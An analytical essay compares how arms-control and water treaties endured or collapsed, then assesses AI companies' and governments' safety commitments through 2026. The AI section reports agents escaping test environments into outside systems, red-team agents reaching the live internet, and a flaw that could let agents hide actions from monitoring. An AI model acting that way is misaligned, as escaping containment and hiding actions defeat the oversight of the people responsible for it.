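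New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Within days, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

Lavrov's offer relies almost entirely on conditional cooperation, with no treaty or inspectors. This is possible because neither side could gain much by moving first. Each could load stored warheads onto existing missiles, but that takes time, and the other could still retaliate. Without inspections, however, each has to estimate how many warheads the other has loaded, and cautious planners will tend to estimate high.

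### Restraint during a war

In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro examined restraint under far greater strain. Before the Second World War, Britain and Germany had reasons to avoid three kinds of warfare: submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, the bombing of cities, and poison gas. By the autumn of 1940, only the restraint on gas remained.

In 1936 Germany accepted a rule that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine captain mistook the liner *Athenia* for an armed vessel and sank it, killing more than a hundred people. Hitler at first ordered his submarines to be more careful. The navy pressed him to relax the rules, and within a year it was sinking ships around Britain without warning.

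British and German restraint on bombing broke down through a series of retaliations. Britain began to bomb German industry in May 1940, just after Germany had bombed Rotterdam. In August German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin the next night. Germany then turned its bombers on London. Two players of tit-for-tat can similarly keep retaliating against each other after a single error.

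The mutual restraint on using poison gas in the Second World War survived a serious accident. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly loaded with mustard gas, which poisoned hundreds of people. The Allies hid the cause of the poisonings, and neither side began using gas.

Legro argued that the strength of the rules does not explain the difference, because the rule about submarines was at least as well established as the ban on gas. He pointed to what each armed service believed about war. The German navy had prepared to attack trade with submarines, and the British air force saw bombing as its main purpose. Neither country's army had much use for gas. Fear of retaliation mattered too, since German experts wrongly believed that the Allies also had nerve gas. A service's beliefs are hard to separate from its interests, but Legro's cases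 suggest that restraint is most likely to last when the people who would use a weapon don't want it, which fits Downs and his colleagues' theory rather well.

Political leaders did not always share the soldiers' reluctance. In 1940 Churchill considered using gas if Germany invaded, and he considered it again in 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. His military chiefs advised against it the second time.

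### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan kept the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 through more than one war. It gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the water. India lies upstream and could use the western rivers only in limited ways, such as for power stations that store little water. The World Bank arranged money for the canals and dams that Pakistan needed, and India contributed in yearly instalments.

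The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan outlasted the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999. India paid its instalment under the treaty during the 1965 war. The treaty divided the rivers so that each country could use its share without much help from the other, which left little daily cooperation for a war to interrupt. A joint commission handled the cooperation that was still needed.

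The Indus Waters Treaty came under pressure as India's population and need for electricity grew and Pakistan objected to a series of Indian dams. In 2023 and 2024 India formally asked to revise the terms. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the treaty, saying it would stay suspended until Pakistan stopped supporting terrorism. The treaty has no clause that allows this, and under its terms only a new treaty between the two governments can end it.

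Pakistan warned that it would regard any diversion of its water as an act of war. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May, and the ceasefire did not restore the treaty. In June a court of arbitration ruled that India's suspension of the treaty did not end the court's authority over a dispute about Indian dams, but India does not recognise the court.

India had linked two issues that were kept separate in the treaty. It lacked the reservoirs to hold back much of the western rivers' flow, so the immediate effect was mainly to stop data exchange and the commission's work. The longer-term threat is more serious because India can now plan larger dams without asking Pakistan.

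### One member that leaves and returns

American policy on climate and health has changed with the president. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. It announced in 2020 that it would leave the World Health Organization, reversed that decision in 2021 and left in January 2026. That month the Trump administration also announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, including the United Nations climate convention of 1992.

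Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider the list of organisations the United States plans to leave less drastic than it looks. The country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, such as a timber organisation and a study group on lead and zinc. It is staying in the United Nations and the World Bank, where it has the most power. Some departures may never happen, and a later president could reverse others.

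Other members usually stay when one leaves, but a powerful state's exit can lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed within five years. Argentina announced that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but most members stayed, and in May 2025 they adopted a new agreement on pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the talks may have been easier without the United States, though with less money and expertise.

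*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) casts doubt on any general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse, but finds that losing a founding member makes collapse more likely. The WHO can vaccinate children without American membership because it has many other members, whereas a limit on American and Russian warheads has no other members to sustain it if either country leaves.

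### Why agreements end

Most of these agreements ended for more than one reason. The table separates the cause that seems to have been decisive from the others.

| Agreement | Years | Decisive cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | 1922–36 | Shift in power: Japan rejected a lower rank | Change of government in Japan |
| Submarine rules | 1936–40 | New technology: armed merchant ships with radios made it dangerous to surface and give warning | German navy's plans |
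| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Third parties: North Korea and Iran | Better interceptors; a new president |
| INF Treaty | 1987–2019 | Breach by Russia | Third party: China |
| New START | 2011–26 | Third party: the war in Ukraine | Russian suspension; no agreement on a successor |
| Indus Waters Treaty | 1960–2025 (suspended) | Third party: gunmen in Kashmir | India's growing needs |
| US membership of the Paris agreement | 2016–20, 2021–26 | Change of government | Dispute over costs |

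Some entries are debatable. India would say Pakistan was behind the gunmen, which would make the attack a hostile act by the other party.

The pattern partly matches the statistics on alliances. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predict broken promises, and that major powers and non-democracies break their promises more often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that declining states are especially likely to leave organisations, because their bargaining position will only get worse. Japan's navy was growing stronger, but its leaders also knew that the United States could outbuild them if it tried.

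Third parties helped end four of the seven agreements that ended. Two rivals can be honest with each other and still lose an agreement because of another country's missiles. The obvious remedy is to include the third party, but China has refused to join limits on nuclear forces while its own are much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

A new government is easier to plan for, because most treaties require a member to give notice before leaving. Many states would not sign a treaty they could not leave. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state is the only judge of that, so the length of notice matters. Japan's rivals had two years to prepare, while the ABM and INF treaties required only six months' notice. Six months would offer little protection with a technology in which a few months'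 lead might be decisive.

None of the treaties ended because one side secretly raced to build a decisive weapon, which is what Aschenbrenner fears. The breaches were small or slow enough for the other side to survive them. But none of these treaties covered a weapon that could have won a contest outright within months, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a treaty on such a weapon.

### Does Gray's paradox survive?

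Gray's claim that arms control is impossible between enemies and unnecessary between friends is false if taken literally. The superpowers signed the ABM Treaty while on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, and it limited defences that both had begun to build. It survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. New START's inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. Britain and Germany did not use poison gas on each other in the Second World War, even while they were destroying each other's cities.

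Gray's supporters can reply that the threat of retaliation, rather than any agreement, prevented gas warfare, and that the ABM Treaty banned systems that would not have worked very well. The first reply is fair, but it implies that enemies can share an interest in restraint. The second is somewhat persuasive, since Congress was already sceptical of missile defence, but it applies poorly to the INF Treaty, under which both sides destroyed modern missiles that worked.

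The paradox is more accurate about how agreements end. The naval limits did not outlast Japan's turn towards expansion, and neither the INF Treaty nor New START outlasted the breakdown of relations with Russia. The ABM Treaty illustrates the other half of the paradox. The Bush administration thought the treaty was no longer necessary after the Cold War, and it had ended by the time hostility returned.

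Arms control also shows little sign of turning enemies into friends, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences hopes it can. Relations between Japan and the United States got worse under the naval limits. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union did improve around the time of the INF Treaty, but Gorbachev's change of policy probably caused both the treaty and the improvement. India and Pakistan shared rivers under a treaty for 65 years without becoming less hostile, though the treaty was still valuable because it kept water from becoming another cause of war.

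Rivals can make agreements that restrain them, but these are least secure when relations are worst, so a weaker version of the paradox still holds. All four arms treaties in the table lasted more than ten years, which is how long American and Chinese restraint would need to last under the AI Futures Project's plan. The comparison makes arms control look more successful than it was, because it leaves out treaties that were signed but never came into force, such as SALT II (1979), which the United States Senate never approved, and START II (1993).

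## Whether AI companies and governments have kept their commitments

No treaty limits advanced AI as the naval and nuclear treaties limited ships and missiles. Instead, companies and governments have made promises since 2023, nearly all voluntary. A company or government may hold back alone, several may hold back at about the same time without any obligation to each other, or they may sign a binding agreement. Only the last two show rivals responding to one another.

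### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. None of the commitments was to slow down AI development. Nine more companies joined later.

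In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores may understate the companies' security, since they have good reasons to keep their defences secret, but a rival deciding whether to trust such a promise sees only the same public information.

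At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, each committed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own threshold, so it could make the promise easy to keep by setting the threshold high.

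Twelve companies published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and they scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. Google and xAI were also late, and both faced few consequences. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework by about three months.

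AI companies have shown some restraint in deployment. TAG24 reports that Anthropic withheld a powerful model called Mythos from public release in 2026 to stop hackers from exploiting it. It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the promise not to develop a model, because they do that work in private.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than the others in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, by promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

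Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It also argued that one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that the political climate in Washington was hostile to rules that would bind everyone. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

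This is the clearest case so far of a commitment giving way to competition, and as far as is publicly known, the company had never paused under it. A defender can say that a promise the company would not have kept was worth little, and that stating the condition openly is more honest. But the old pledge may have influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published comparable but looser policies within eight months of Anthropic's.

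The new condition could be hard to satisfy. If three companies are roughly level, each can truthfully say it has no significant lead, and none will pause. Aschenbrenner's argument about narrow leads, which he made about countries, applies equally well to companies.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after AI agents escaped closed test environments and entered outside systems without permission. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. For two weeks, the company paused the training that prepares models for release, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic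 said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. From 20 September it stopped training its most capable models, testing them and letting them use tools. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted on 1 October.

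The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence, so nobody else could say whether the company had met it. On 22 October, two non-profit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

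Competitors showed little sign of slowing down to match OpenAI's pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during the pause. A launch mostly reflects earlier training, so these launches do not prove that either company was training at full speed at the time. Meta did delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

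OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of about 25 days. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose more than a quarter of its lead if it stopped completely for that long. But 25 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

The pledge to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic and then OpenAI made on 12 September, has had a better start. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted it. They had often tested a finished model shortly before its release, but incidents such as the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, when no outsider was checking. Testing a model alone also does not reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal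 use of the model.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). They promised to maintain internal controls, form a board committee and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", and that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to. A company could therefore hire an evaluator, show it very little and still claim to have kept its commitments.

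Anthropic acted on its own, stronger pledge within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

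OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
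| **Access** | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Selected models, data, records and staff, for an agreed set of questions over four months |
| **Talking to staff** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Apollo may publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
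| **Publishing** | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Disclosing limits** | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something |

The other arrangements at OpenAI are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. METR will at first focus on OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

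Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly meet that lower standard. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards the original pledge. If it is not, the weaker joint promise will have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from the stronger one Altman made two and a half weeks before the accord.

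Anthropic's arrangements also have weak points. METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access, and organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025, to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

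Evaluators also rely on employees willing to speak to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

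A law could do more to hold companies to such promises, since a company that breaks the law can face penalties it did not choose. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court has yet to rule on the state's claims, but the suit gives AI companies a reason to prevent such incidents whatever their rivals do.

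### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either country has broken this understanding, but neither can inspect the other's command systems. The promise was also shallow, as Downs and his colleagues use the word, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement left both free to use AI for early warning or for advice to commanders, where a mistake could also start a war. Little further cooperation followed for a year and a half.

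At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That aim suits both governments because neither has to restrain itself. Shortly before the summit, they had been quarrelling over American accusations that Chinese entities were stealing technology on an industrial scale.

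The leaders met again in Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Late that night, the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese and American texts together. The Chinese text is almost the same but keeps the term AI, and it commits to the next exchange "in November" rather than "by November".

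Those sentences set up talks but put no limit on what either country may build. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American text does not define an incident. She quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what kind of notice the two sides would give each other. Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested likely cases, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

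On 10 November Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By the end of November there was no public sign that the channel was working.

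A dispute over chips put pressure on the talks. On 16 November the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi nonetheless received Trump warmly in Shenzhen three days later, and the two discussed AI as planned. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI, although The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. No public account of a separate session of the new dialogue had appeared by the end of the month.

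This was a better result than in August 2022, when China suspended talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The suspended talks included meetings on safety at sea and in the air that dated from a 1998 agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* records that these meetings resumed only in April 2024. The two countries therefore went without a channel meant to prevent accidents between their armed forces for 20 months of high tension. The AI channel could also be suspended, and it lacks the 24-year history that the maritime meetings had in 2022.

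After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the understanding. China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only Xi's more general wish that AI remain under human control.

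A precise version of this promise would require a significant change in behavior. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their adversaries, and a strict rule on human control would take away that speed. Without a definition of human control, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has arguably kept the promise.

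Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but gives no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same press conference, Trump repeated his view that whoever wins in AI wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

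### Restraint while a rival is gaining

Nearly all the restraint so far has come from one party acting alone, as when OpenAI stopped training or Anthropic withheld Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, but each was dealing with its own systems, and neither is known to have made its pause conditional on the other's. OpenAI did respond to Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, but that bargain concerns openness more than the speed of development. The leading companies have no binding agreement with each other to limit AI development, and neither do the United States and China.

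A company's pause after its own accident is weak evidence of how it would behave in a race. A company with no interest in cooperation would often pause too, because escaped agents can damage its systems and expose it to lawsuits. Suppose a company that would keep a bargain with a rival pauses after such an accident 95% of the time, and one that would break it pauses 80% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, seeing a pause raises the chance that the company would keep the bargain from 50% to only 54%. OpenAI also restarted as soon as it considered its own systems secure, as either kind of company would.

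What parties do when they fear falling behind is better evidence, and so far it suggests the opposite. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, on the grounds that competitors might carry on, and the American government tightened its chip controls three days before its president discussed joint safeguards with Xi. The main exception is Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in before any competitor had agreed to. This exposed the company to criticism that its rivals could still avoid, but didn't slow it down.

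Outside evaluators could eventually make more difficult agreements possible, such as a mutual slowdown in training. METR is to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other had slowed its training. But the published terms cover risks and safeguards, and do not give METR a role in confirming the pace of either company's work.
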